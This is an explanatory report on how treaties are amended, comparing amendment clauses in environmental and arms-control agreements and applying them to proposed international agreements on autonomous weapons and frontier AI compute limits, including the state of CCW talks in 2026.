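# Amendment procedures in international agreements on AI weapons and frontier AI development

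## What does it mean to amend a treaty, and which AI agreements are at issue?

An amendment is a formal change to the text of a treaty, a written agreement by which states bind themselves under international law. Many treaties contain a clause that sets out who may propose an amendment, how many states must agree to it, and when it takes effect. If a treaty has no such clause, the default rules of general treaty law apply.

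Amendment rules matter most when what a treaty regulates keeps changing, and artificial intelligence (AI) is among the clearest cases. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed two kinds of AI agreement. One would ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision. The other would limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Neither kind of agreement is in force, so anyone drafting an amendment clause for one has to work from treaty law, the record of older arms-control and environmental treaties, and the draft AI texts.

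### Joining a treaty, and changing it

States usually join a treaty in two steps. A government first signs and later, typically after approval at home, ratifies, which means it formally consents to be bound. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for treaties, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify (Article 18). The Convention defines a State Party as a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. A state that has ratified is therefore not yet a party if too few others have ratified for the treaty to take effect.

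The only international treaty on AI that states have so far opened for signature shows the gap. It is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, drawn up under the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's register of the convention lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but no other ratification and no date of entry into force, so on that record the convention has no State Party.

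An amendment goes through much the same process as a treaty. States first adopt it by agreeing on the wording, and it takes legal effect later, when it enters into force. Its coverage is the set of states it then binds. States can adopt an amendment unanimously but never ratify it in sufficient numbers for it to enter into force, and an amendment that does enter into force can bind only half the parties.

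### The default rules

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention is very short. Parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and the ordinary rules for making treaties apply to that agreement unless the treaty provides otherwise. In law, then, an amendment is a small new treaty about an old one, and the defaults for each stage follow from that:

- For adoption, Article 9 requires the consent of all the states that took part in drawing up the text. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting is enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule.
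- For entry into force, Article 24 leaves the matter to whatever the text provides or the negotiating states agree. If they have settled nothing, every negotiating state has to consent first.
- For coverage, Article 40(4) is the rule that matters most. The amending agreement does not bind an existing party that has not joined it.

Article 40 also requires anyone who proposes to amend a multilateral treaty for all its parties to notify every state that has consented to be bound. Each of those states has a right to take part in the decision and in the negotiation. Article 41 lets a smaller group of parties change the treaty only among themselves. If the treaty does not address such changes, the group may make one only if it does not affect the other parties' rights and obligations or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

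Suppose that states A, B and C are parties to a treaty with a compute threshold, a cap on the number of computing operations a developer may use to train one AI model. An amendment halving the cap enters into force after A and B ratify it and C refuses. The lower cap now applies between A and B. The original cap still applies between C and each of the others, because Article 30(4)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies the treaty that both states have accepted. State D joins a year later. Unless it declares otherwise, D becomes a party to the amended treaty and, in its dealings with C, to the original one. This two-tier regime would be awkward for any treaty, and it could be a much more serious problem here if the largest models are built in C.

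Under Article 40, these rules apply unless the treaty provides otherwise, so drafters can write that a two-thirds vote binds everyone, or that a state's silence counts as consent. A state that ratifies such a treaty has agreed in advance that it may be outvoted.

The default rules also have practical limits. The United Nations treaty collection lists 119 parties to the Vienna Convention, well short of all states, and under Article 4 the Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. Customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, fills some of these gaps. Negotiators who expect a treaty to need changing would do better to include amendment rules in it.

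### Why states need a lawful way to change their minds

A state that finds a treaty out of date has few options if the text provides no way to change it. *Arms-control treaties*, a 1984 article by Delcoigne, Rossi and Veenendaal in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the law as a balance between two old principles. The first, *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), obliges states to perform in good faith what they have consented to. A state therefore cannot revise a treaty on its own, and it has no legal right to demand a change unless the treaty gives it one. Under the second, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing as they are"), a treaty can stop being binding when the circumstances on which it rested have fundamentally changed.

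The second principle survives in a narrow form in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. A state may invoke a change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Delcoigne and colleagues called this standard somewhat high and inflexible, and it looks even higher for AI. Everyone who negotiates an AI treaty in the 2020s expects the technology to change quickly, so a party would have trouble arguing later that rapid progress was unforeseen. Even a successful claim would not update the treaty for the states that remain, because Article 62 only lets a state leave or suspend it.

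Revision and review clauses developed as a middle ground between the two principles. ("Revision" is the 1984 article's word for what most lawyers would call amendment.) Delcoigne and colleagues traced the clauses to commerce, where an Anglo-Portuguese treaty of 1654 already let rates fall along with the price of goods. The clauses reached weapons law in 1868, when the parties to the Declaration of St Petersburg reserved the right to come to a new understanding in view of "future improvements which may be effected in the armament of troops". The worry that weapons technology would outpace treaties is therefore more than 150 years old. The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 went further and called for reconsidering its arms-reduction plans at least every ten years.

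After 1945, treaties normally included both kinds of clause but kept them separate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, was among the first multilateral arms-control treaties to do this. Its Article 8 sets out an amendment procedure and separately provides for a conference to examine how the treaty is working, first after five years and then at five-year intervals if a majority of parties wants it. The Biological Weapons Convention and the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-ballistic missiles also have separate provisions for amendment and review.

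Delcoigne and colleagues concluded that review and revision differ mostly in degree. Review helps the parties reach objectives they have already agreed on, while revision sets up a procedure for changing those objectives. They pointed to the Antarctic Treaty, whose review clause works in practice as a revision clause, and argued that it would be odd to convene states to discuss what they cannot change. This describes the politics fairly, but under the usual modern clause the legal distinction is sharper than they suggested. A review conference can end in a declaration, a work programme or a recommendation to amend, all of which leave the treaty's text unchanged.

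### Changing a treaty without amending its main text

Review and subsequent agreement are two of several procedures related to amendment. Under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account any later agreement between the parties on what it means or how it applies. Such an agreement generally needs no new ratification, which makes it quick. If a treaty banned weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", its parties could later agree that a certain kind of supervision does not qualify. But "the parties" most naturally means all of them, so a single objector can block the agreement. The treaty's wording must also leave room for interpretation, as "meaningful" clearly does. A numerical cap leaves almost none, and parties who "interpreted" it as a different number would in effect be amending the treaty.

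States can also add a protocol, which is a separate treaty attached to a parent treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum in Geneva where states have discussed autonomous weapons, has a general framework and a protocol for each type of weapon. A protocol needs its own ratifications and, like an amendment under the default rules, binds only the states that ratify it. Unlike an amendment, it can be added without reopening the parent treaty's existing articles, which may be the main attraction for states that fear losing what they already have.

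The remaining route is to change an annex, the part at the back of a treaty where drafters tend to put lists, technical definitions and figures. Article 31(2) treats annexes as part of a treaty's text, so by default a change to an annex is an amendment like any other and has to go through every stage described above. An annex is faster to change only if the treaty gives it a simplified procedure, for example one in which a change takes effect unless states object within a set time.

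### Where AI diplomacy stands

No treaty bans or regulates autonomous weapons, and the Geneva talks of November 2026 did not produce one. The United States and China have an oral understanding. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Its scope is also unclear, because Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* refer at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to a "major military operation". The Vienna Convention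 applies to written agreements, so its amendment rules do not cover this understanding. Outside the military field, the two governments are still at the stage of talks. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, and has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

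Other governments want more, but nothing they have proposed is binding yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The most specific government plan is Britain's "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts,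 and public benefit. These are principles, and the announcement contains no numerical limit or amendment procedure. The compact is still only a British proposal and would not stop AI development, as Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes. Draft treaty text on frontier AI comes from outside government. One example is the draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, which MIRI's *Summary* describes. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope for now of a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development and argues for an international standards body instead.

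### The design problem

Developers can build a new AI model in months, but treaties can take years. Conference delegates adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. The Council of Europe's AI convention received its first signatures in September 2024 and its first ratification 20 months later. An amendment can be shorter and less contentious than a whole treaty, but under the default rules it still needs the same negotiation and national approvals. Even the Manchester Compact, which is not a treaty, has a target date of late November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the same week, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote that the prospect of AI improving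 itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months".

As MIRI notes, better algorithms and hardware keep making it easier to train a dangerous model, so a compute threshold that is strict at signature can be lax by the time the last parliament has ratified the treaty. If parties could amend the treaty only through a similarly slow process, its threshold would be outdated for much of the time it was in force. Speeding up every amendment is also risky, because a procedure that lets parties tighten a limit quickly may also let them loosen it, or let a majority change obligations in ways that a state would never have accepted at the outset. The drafters of an AI treaty have to decide which provisions should change as quickly as the technology and who can change them.

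## What amendment procedures do treaties use?

Treaty law lets drafters choose almost any amendment procedure, and negotiators have tried many. The best count comes from environmental law, where treaties have to keep up with changing scientific knowledge. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) classifies the amendment procedures in 691 multilateral environmental agreements that states signed between 1857 and 2015.

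Most of the agreements came from a database led by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. Each had to be legally binding, involve at least three states, and have managing human effects on nature as one of its main purposes. Agreements on fisheries, air pollution, shared rivers and nuclear testing all qualify. Bélanger and Morin first searched each text for any reference to amending the treaty or its annexes. They then kept only the provisions that set out a procedure, which they found in 335 agreements (48.5 percent). Parties can still amend the other 356 under the default rules. An earlier count by Malgosia Fitzmaurice and Panos Merkouris found 69 percent, but it also included clauses on revision and modification. For amendment clauses alone, the two datasets give nearly the same figure.

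The 335 agreements contain 491 procedures, because a treaty can have one rule for its main text and another for its annexes. Bélanger and Morin coded each procedure by its rules for adoption, entry into force and coverage. They distinguished four rules for each stage, plus silence, which makes 124 combinations, excluding silence on all three. Negotiators had used 52 of them. Where a clause was silent on one stage, the coders filled the gap from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They then merged similar combinations until four families remained. Only two procedures were worded too unclearly to classify.

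### The four families

| Family | Who can block an amendment? | Whom does it bind? | Share of the 491 procedures | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Any party | All parties, because all have consented | 33.8% (166) | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Any party, but only at adoption | Parties that accept it | 20.4% (100) | 13 |
| Soft Majority | No single party | Parties that accept it | 39.3% (193) | 38 |
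| Hard Majority | No single party | Every state that stays in the treaty | 6.1% (30) | 30 |

The eight Arctic states, which include the United States and Russia, wrote a Hard Veto into their agreement on oil spills. Article 19 of the *2013 Agreement on Arctic Marine Oil Pollution* (Centre for International Law, 2013) allows amendment only "by written agreement of all the Parties". An amendment takes effect 120 days after the last party reports that it has completed its domestic procedures. A single parliament that never votes on an amendment can therefore block it for all eight states, even if that country's government signed it. Bélanger and Morin consider this kind of procedure little easier than negotiating a new treaty.

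A Soft Veto removes that second obstacle. Under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, the parties present at a session of the governing body must adopt an amendment by consensus. Once two-thirds of all parties have ratified the amendment, it enters into force among those that have ratified it. A government can avoid the embarrassment of blocking a popular amendment by accepting it at the session and then never ratifying it. Bélanger and Morin warn that Soft Veto procedures may encourage such "empty promises".

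Article 15 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* is a typical Soft Majority clause. The parties must first try for consensus, but as a last resort three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt an amendment. The amendment takes effect only if three-quarters of all the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. Abstentions do not count as votes, so if only 100 of 190 parties vote yes or no, 75 can adopt the text, but 143 must accept it. Diplomats tend to avoid votes even where the rules allow them, so the majority rule mostly serves as a threat during talks that aim at consensus.

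Hard Majority clauses take away the right to stay in the treaty on the old terms. The agreement that set up the Global Crop Diversity Trust, a fund for seed collections, provides that amendments take effect "for all Parties" once two-thirds have ratified. The International Tropical Timber Agreement instead removes members that fail to accept an amendment in time. It also counts the votes of producers and consumers separately, so neither bloc can pass an amendment without the other's support. A frontier AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities among the states that build the most capable models and the states that do not.

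### Control, adaptability and flexibility

Bélanger and Morin treat the choice between these families as a trade-off among control, adaptability and flexibility. Control is an individual state's power over changes to the treaty. Adaptability is how easily states can get the changes they want, and flexibility is how easily a state can obtain obligations that differ from those of other states.

Suppose that 19 of a treaty's 20 parties want to halve its compute threshold and one refuses. Under a Hard Veto, the old threshold stays for everyone. Under a Soft Veto, the objector can also keep the old threshold for everyone by blocking adoption. If it lets the amendment be adopted but doesn't ratify it, the other 19 can go ahead without it. Under a Soft Majority, the 19 can adopt the new threshold despite the objection, while the objector keeps the old one. Under a Hard Majority, the objector must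 accept the new threshold or leave the treaty.

No family of procedures maximizes control, adaptability and flexibility together. A Hard Veto gives a state the most control, but very little adaptability and no flexibility. A Soft Majority is adaptable and flexible, but a state loses the power to stop others from changing the treaty. It keeps a say over its own obligations, and Bélanger and Morin argue that this protection makes majority voting tolerable. The drawback is that the treaty can fragment into different sets of obligations, as has happened under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants.

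Under Hard Majority clauses, no state can block an amendment or opt out of it, but an outvoted state can still leave the treaty. The majority therefore has to consider whether the treaty would still be worth having without that state, which matters most when the objector is one of the states the treaty exists to restrain. Perhaps for this reason, states rarely use these clauses for anything important. Only 16 procedures can bind a state that has not accepted the change and does not automatically lose its membership, and most of those concern minor matters. The International Plant Protection Convention, for example, allows this only for amendments that create no new obligations. A few clauses cover more than minor matters, including one in the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty, but Bélanger and Morin found that parties had never amended the treaties concerned.

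About a third of new environmental agreements had an amendment procedure until the end of the 1960s, and almost 70 percent did by the early 2000s. The mix of families hardly changed, so negotiators have not become more willing to give up their vetoes. Hard and Soft Vetoes together still make up 54 percent of all procedures, although the majority families cover far more states because large treaties tend to use them. Among procedures for annexes alone, 53 percent are Soft Majority, because parties accept different numbers for different parties more easily than different basic obligations.

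### Do amendment clauses cause amendments?

Among the 664 environmental agreements for which Bélanger and Morin had data, those with an amendment procedure have been amended 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without one. They take this gap as a sign that the clauses are useful. They may well be right, since a known procedure spares parties an argument about how to amend the agreement, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the clauses cause.

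Negotiators are more likely to include an amendment clause when they expect to need it, for instance because the treaty has a list of chemicals that will grow. Such a treaty would probably change more often than a statement of principles even if both had the same clause. Agreements with an amendment procedure also tend to have more parties, with a median of 13 compared with six for agreements without one. Six states that want new rules can write a new treaty, which would not count as an amendment to the old one. Age biases a comparison of amendment rates in the other direction, because agreements with a procedure tend to be younger and have had less time to be amended.

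The amendments counted in these averages all come from a minority of the sampled agreements, including for agreements with an amendment procedure. Among agreements that parties have amended at least once, the average is 5.58 amendments for those with a procedure and 2.33 for those without. Dividing the overall averages by these figures implies that parties have amended only about a quarter of the agreements with a procedure and about 4 percent of those without.

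The results for the four families also do not consistently match how easy each one makes amendment. Agreements with Soft Majority procedures average 2.75 amendments, as expected if easier rules lead to more changes, but those with a Soft Veto average only 0.62, fewer than the 0.87 for the stricter Hard Veto. A treaty's subject and how much its parties want change must account for much of the differences. A drafter can reasonably conclude that an amendment clause helps, but not that adding one to an AI treaty would make its parties amend it fourteen times as often.

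### What powerful states choose

Bélanger and Morin also compared the procedures with the balance of power among the parties. Their index of that balance is the richest party's share of the parties' combined GDP minus the share it would have if all had equal GDPs. In a treaty among five states where one has 60 percent of the combined GDP, the index is 0.60 minus 0.20, or 0.40.

Agreements among unequal parties are less likely to have an amendment procedure. The median index is 0.30 for agreements without one and 0.23 for those with one. When such agreements do have a procedure, it tends to be a Hard Veto. The medians for all four families are low, but the upper quartile for the Hard Veto is 0.51, while no other family's exceeds 0.30. Bélanger and Morin hypothesize that a dominant state has the advantage in ordinary bargaining and sees no reason to replace it with a rule that would let others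 change the treaty without its agreement. They leave this hypothesis for later research to test.

The index is hard to separate from the size of the treaty. In a nearly universal agreement, it cannot rise much above the largest economy's share of world output, which is about a quarter today. Only small agreements can score 0.5, and they tend to use vetoes anyway, because unanimity is much easier to reach among eight states than among 190. The index also accounts for only the richest party, so it cannot distinguish a treaty with one dominant member from a treaty with two.

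For an agreement led by the United States and China, the figures for individual countries may be more useful. Agreements that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have a Hard Veto and less likely to have a Hard Majority. China's agreements are more likely to have a Soft Majority, probably because most of them are large, and large treaties tend to have Soft Majority procedures whoever joins them. China had joined only 90 of the agreements, against an average of 174 for the states in the comparison, and its agreements had 102 parties on average. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that China would accept majority rule in a treaty that limited its own leading AI developers.

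Both governments would probably insist on a veto. In a purely bilateral agreement, each would have one anyway. In a wider treaty, a Soft Majority clause would already let either of them refuse a tighter compute threshold for itself, but a veto would also let it stop everyone else from adopting the threshold. That could matter a good deal if the other parties included states that make AI chips or host large data centres for foreign companies.

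Environmental treaties are an imperfect guide. States usually still gain something from keeping a limit on a pollutant after another state opts out, but keeping a limit on a weapon may leave them worse off, because they have given up something that a rival still has. Military planners could therefore reject the flexibility that makes Soft Majority clauses popular in environmental law. The survey also leaves out all bilateral treaties, including much of the arms control between Washington and Moscow. It does not cover secrecy or verification, which could decide whether a state is willing to ratify a lower limit. Its lessons probably apply best to the technical side of a frontier AI agreement, where a compute threshold resembles a limit on emissions, and less well to a ban on autonomous weapons.

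### Vetoes for named states

Some arms-control treaties combine majority voting with vetoes for the most important states. An early example in the survey is the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which lets each of its three original parties, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, veto amendments. An amendment that none of them vetoes can bind other parties without their consent.

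The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a more elaborate version. Under Article VIII, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), any party may propose an amendment, but a conference to consider it meets only if a third of the parties ask for one. A majority of all parties must then approve the text, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every other party that sat on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the date when the proposal was circulated. The amendment enters into force once a majority of parties, again including all of these states, has ratified it, but it binds only the parties that ratify. The clause is in effect a Soft Majority with vetoes for a group of states, each of which can block an amendment at either approval or ratification.

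The group of states that can veto an amendment is much larger than the five nuclear-weapon states. The Board that the IAEA (2025) announced for 2025–2026 has 35 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. India and Pakistan are also members, but they have never joined the treaty and so have no vote on its amendment. The other 28 members, among them Luxembourg, Togo and Jordan, are parties, so 33 states can veto any amendment circulated in that period. The group changes with the Board's membership, but a party that held a seat on the date of circulation keeps its veto over that amendment after leaving the Board.

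This odd-looking rule addresses a problem that drafters of AI treaties will also face. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so that part of the list can never grow. But the Board's rules reserve some seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology, so new technical powers can acquire a veto without any change to the treaty. A frontier AI treaty that named only the United States and China would give no special role to a third country that caught up later. A list based on a measure of capability, such as a country's computing power, could add such countries, though each addition would make amendment harder.

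### The odds of ratification

Suppose a treaty has 190 parties and each ratifies an amendment with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them ratify is 0.99^190, or about 0.15, so an amendment that almost every government supports would fail about 85% of the time under a Hard Veto. If only two-thirds of the parties (127) must ratify, the amendment is almost certain to succeed.

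Suppose an amendment needs ratification by two named states, while any number of other states can stay out. If each named state ratifies with a probability of 0.9, the amendment passes with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Also requiring two-thirds of the other parties to ratify would barely change this as long as most of them were keen. With 33 required ratifiers, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the probability is about 0.72 if each ratifies with a probability of 0.99, but only about 0.03 if each does so with a probability of 0.9. Amendment therefore remains feasible when a few states hold vetoes, but as their number grows, it soon becomes almost as difficult as under a unanimity rule.

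Real decisions are not independent. Allies follow one another, rivals wait for each other, and a serious AI accident could move many governments at once. This makes little difference for the two named states, because the chance that both ratify stays between 0.8 and 0.9 however their decisions are linked. With 190 parties, the chance of unanimity could range from zero, if their objections tended to fall on different occasions, to 0.99, if they all moved together. The figure of 0.15 illustrates how vetoes accumulate and is not a forecast.

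The near-certainty that an amendment passes under the two-thirds rule also depends on assuming that each state is very likely to ratify. If each state's probability of ratifying is 0.75, the amendment still passes more than 99 times in 100, but at 0.6 it passes about three times in 100. The probability is often well below 0.99, even for governments that voted for the text. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes an amendment to the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, that would enlarge the Board of Governors. Members adopted it almost unanimously in 1999, but by 2025 only 68 had accepted it, and it needed 120, two-thirds of the membership. On average, fewer than two members a year have accepted it, while the number required has risen from 96 in 2007 as new states have joined the agency.

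The two-thirds rule alone cannot explain the delay, because earlier changes to the Board passed under the same Statute. An amendment adopted in 1961 took effect in 1963, one from 1970 in 1973, and one from 1984 in 1990. But the 1999 amendment also requires the Board to adopt a list assigning every member to a region, and the General Conference to confirm it, each by 90 percent of those voting. According to Mayhew, some governments regard the mere existence of such a list as too sensitive to discuss. States may see little point in accepting an amendment that could stay blocked even after 120 acceptances. Drafters can at least prevent the number of required acceptances from rising as new states join. Some treaties do this by counting only the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted.

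## How could rules on autonomous weapons be amended?

States have no binding rules on autonomous weapons yet, but they have agreed on a list of what such rules might contain. The current talks are taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. If the talks lead to a new protocol, Article 8 of the CCW will govern how its parties can amend it. If the talks fail and supporters of a ban write their own treaty, they can choose their own amendment procedure.

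### Where the talks stand

A group of governmental experts has discussed these weapons under the CCW for about a decade. Its last mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, by a former member of the US delegation, this meant the elements could go into a treaty or a non-binding document such as a code of conduct.

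The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), affirms that the existing laws of war apply to it, and calls for control and human judgement over its use. The report also lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

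Reaching consensus required cuts to the report. Brazil complained at the same meeting that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had included. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute. The chair had also dropped a paragraph on manufacturing autonomous weapons. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

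In November the CCW's review conference considered the report and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the expert group can still recommend a binding protocol.

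Russia was the main obstacle. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, and Brazil and Panama had called in September for a new CCW protocol. Supporters of binding rules softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

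Whether the instrument will need an amendment procedure depends on whether its rules are binding. Governments can replace optional guidelines without ratification whenever they agree on better ones. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, in which only the binding part would need a formal procedure. Such a document could be fairly easy to update, but its drafters would be tempted to put anything difficult in the non-binding part.

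### Article 8 of the CCW

Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2001), the current version of the CCW, any party may propose an amendment to the Convention or to a protocol it has accepted. The proposal goes to the UN secretary-general, who asks all the parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority of at least 18 parties agrees, the secretary-general must convene one promptly. With 128 parties, a majority is 65.

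Any party may propose a new protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover, and 65 parties can force a conference on it, as with an amendment. But the secretary-general must invite every state to that conference, and states outside the CCW may take full part in the negotiations, whereas they are only observers at a conference on amendments.

Parties can also amend the rules at a review conference. Under Article 8(3), a CCW review conference can adopt both amendments and new protocols, whereas in most treaties such a meeting cannot change the text. The first CCW review conference amended the protocol on mines in 1996, and the second widened the scope of the whole Convention in 2001.

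Adopting a new protocol or amendment is harder than calling a conference to consider one. Article 8 requires a conference to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and uses similar wording for amendments. It does not mention consensus, but the negotiators adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980, and the parties still make their decisions that way. A majority can therefore call a conference over Russia's objections, but it cannot adopt a protocol or amendment there if Russia objects.

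This limits what supporters of a treaty could gain from Article 8 now. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), a paper by a coalition of campaign groups, recommended using the article if the review conference failed to agree on negotiations, an idea Panama also raised in September. The paper counted 66 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, just enough to force a conference. But some of these governments might not vote to force one on the major military powers, and any state that attended could still refuse to adopt the result. *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (Liu, 2026) points out that opponents could even agree to negotiations and then block the protocol at the end.

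Once a protocol exists, only the states that have accepted it may adopt amendments to it, so a state that stays out loses its veto over the text. For example, if 40 CCW parties accepted a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the 40 could adopt an amendment without Russia's consent.

The protocol's 40 parties would still need support from at least 25 states outside it to call an amendment conference, because that requires a majority of all CCW parties. They could instead wait for the next review conference, but Russia would be there too, and in November it showed how much a single delegation can obstruct by objecting to the agenda on the first day.

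Each of the 40 would also have a veto over amendments under Article 8, so a government that wanted to keep the protocol weak could do more damage by joining than by staying out. Supporters of a treaty usually want as many military powers as possible to join, but each reluctant power they persuade would make this protocol harder to strengthen.

After adoption, an amendment needs the consent of only 20 states. It takes effect for those states six months later, and for others as they accept it. This procedure is a Soft Veto in Bélanger and Morin's classification.

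### What a new protocol would inherit

A protocol on autonomous weapons would come with several other CCW rules, each of which affects how much an amendment could achieve.

- Each protocol is optional. A state has to accept at least two protocols when it joins the CCW, but it can choose which ones. It can then take part in CCW meetings indefinitely without accepting any rules on autonomous weapons.
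- A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, so it could start without any of the leading developers of these weapons.
- If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, Article 7 keeps the protocol in force only among the states that have. They owe nothing under it to the outsider unless the outsider accepts and applies its rules.
- A party can leave on one year's notice. If it is fighting a war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.
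- Article 1(7) allows any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 to set its own scope. The CCW does not normally cover riots and other internal disturbances, but a new protocol could.

The rule on wars with outsiders partly addresses the worry that limiting a weapon leaves a state worse off than a rival that is not bound by the limit. A party at war with a state outside the protocol could use its autonomous weapons as freely as its enemy. But this helps only with rules on use, because a party that had obeyed a ban on developing a weapon would have none to use.

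Article 1(7) of the CCW expressly lets new protocols vary their scope, but nothing in the treaty expressly lets them replace the amendment procedure in Article 8. Treaty law generally allows states to agree on a different rule, so a protocol could probably include a faster procedure, for instance for a technical annex. Its drafters should set out that procedure in full, because a party that disliked a later change could otherwise argue that Article 8 was the only lawful way to amend the protocol.

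### A separate treaty

States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and nuclear weapons. Liu notes that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months to negotiate and that talks on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed a UN General Assembly resolution. Both negotiations allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The amendment clauses of these treaties, and of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, also provide for majority voting.

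| | Support needed to consider a proposal | Adoption | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol (Article 8) | Majority of all CCW parties, and at least 18 | Consensus of the protocol's parties | Six months after 20 states consent |
| Mine Ban Treaty (Article 13) | Majority of parties, within 30 days | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | When a majority of parties have accepted |
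| Convention on Cluster Munitions (Article 13) | Majority of parties, within 90 days | Two-thirds of parties present and voting | When a majority of those that were parties at adoption have accepted |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (Article 10) | Majority of parties, within 90 days | Two-thirds of all parties | 90 days after a majority of those that were parties at adoption have ratified or accepted |

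All four procedures bind only the states that accept the amendment. The three stand-alone treaties therefore have Soft Majority clauses.

Small differences in wording can change how hard a treaty is to amend. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and 60 of them attend a meeting and vote. Under the landmine and cluster munition clauses, 40 votes are enough to adopt an amendment. The nuclear weapons clause would require 67, so the 60 could not adopt one even if they all agreed. The Mine Ban Treaty also does not specify when to count the majority needed for an amendment to enter into force, so the number required could rise as new states join, as it has for the IAEA's Statute. The two later treaties fix that number when the amendment is adopted.

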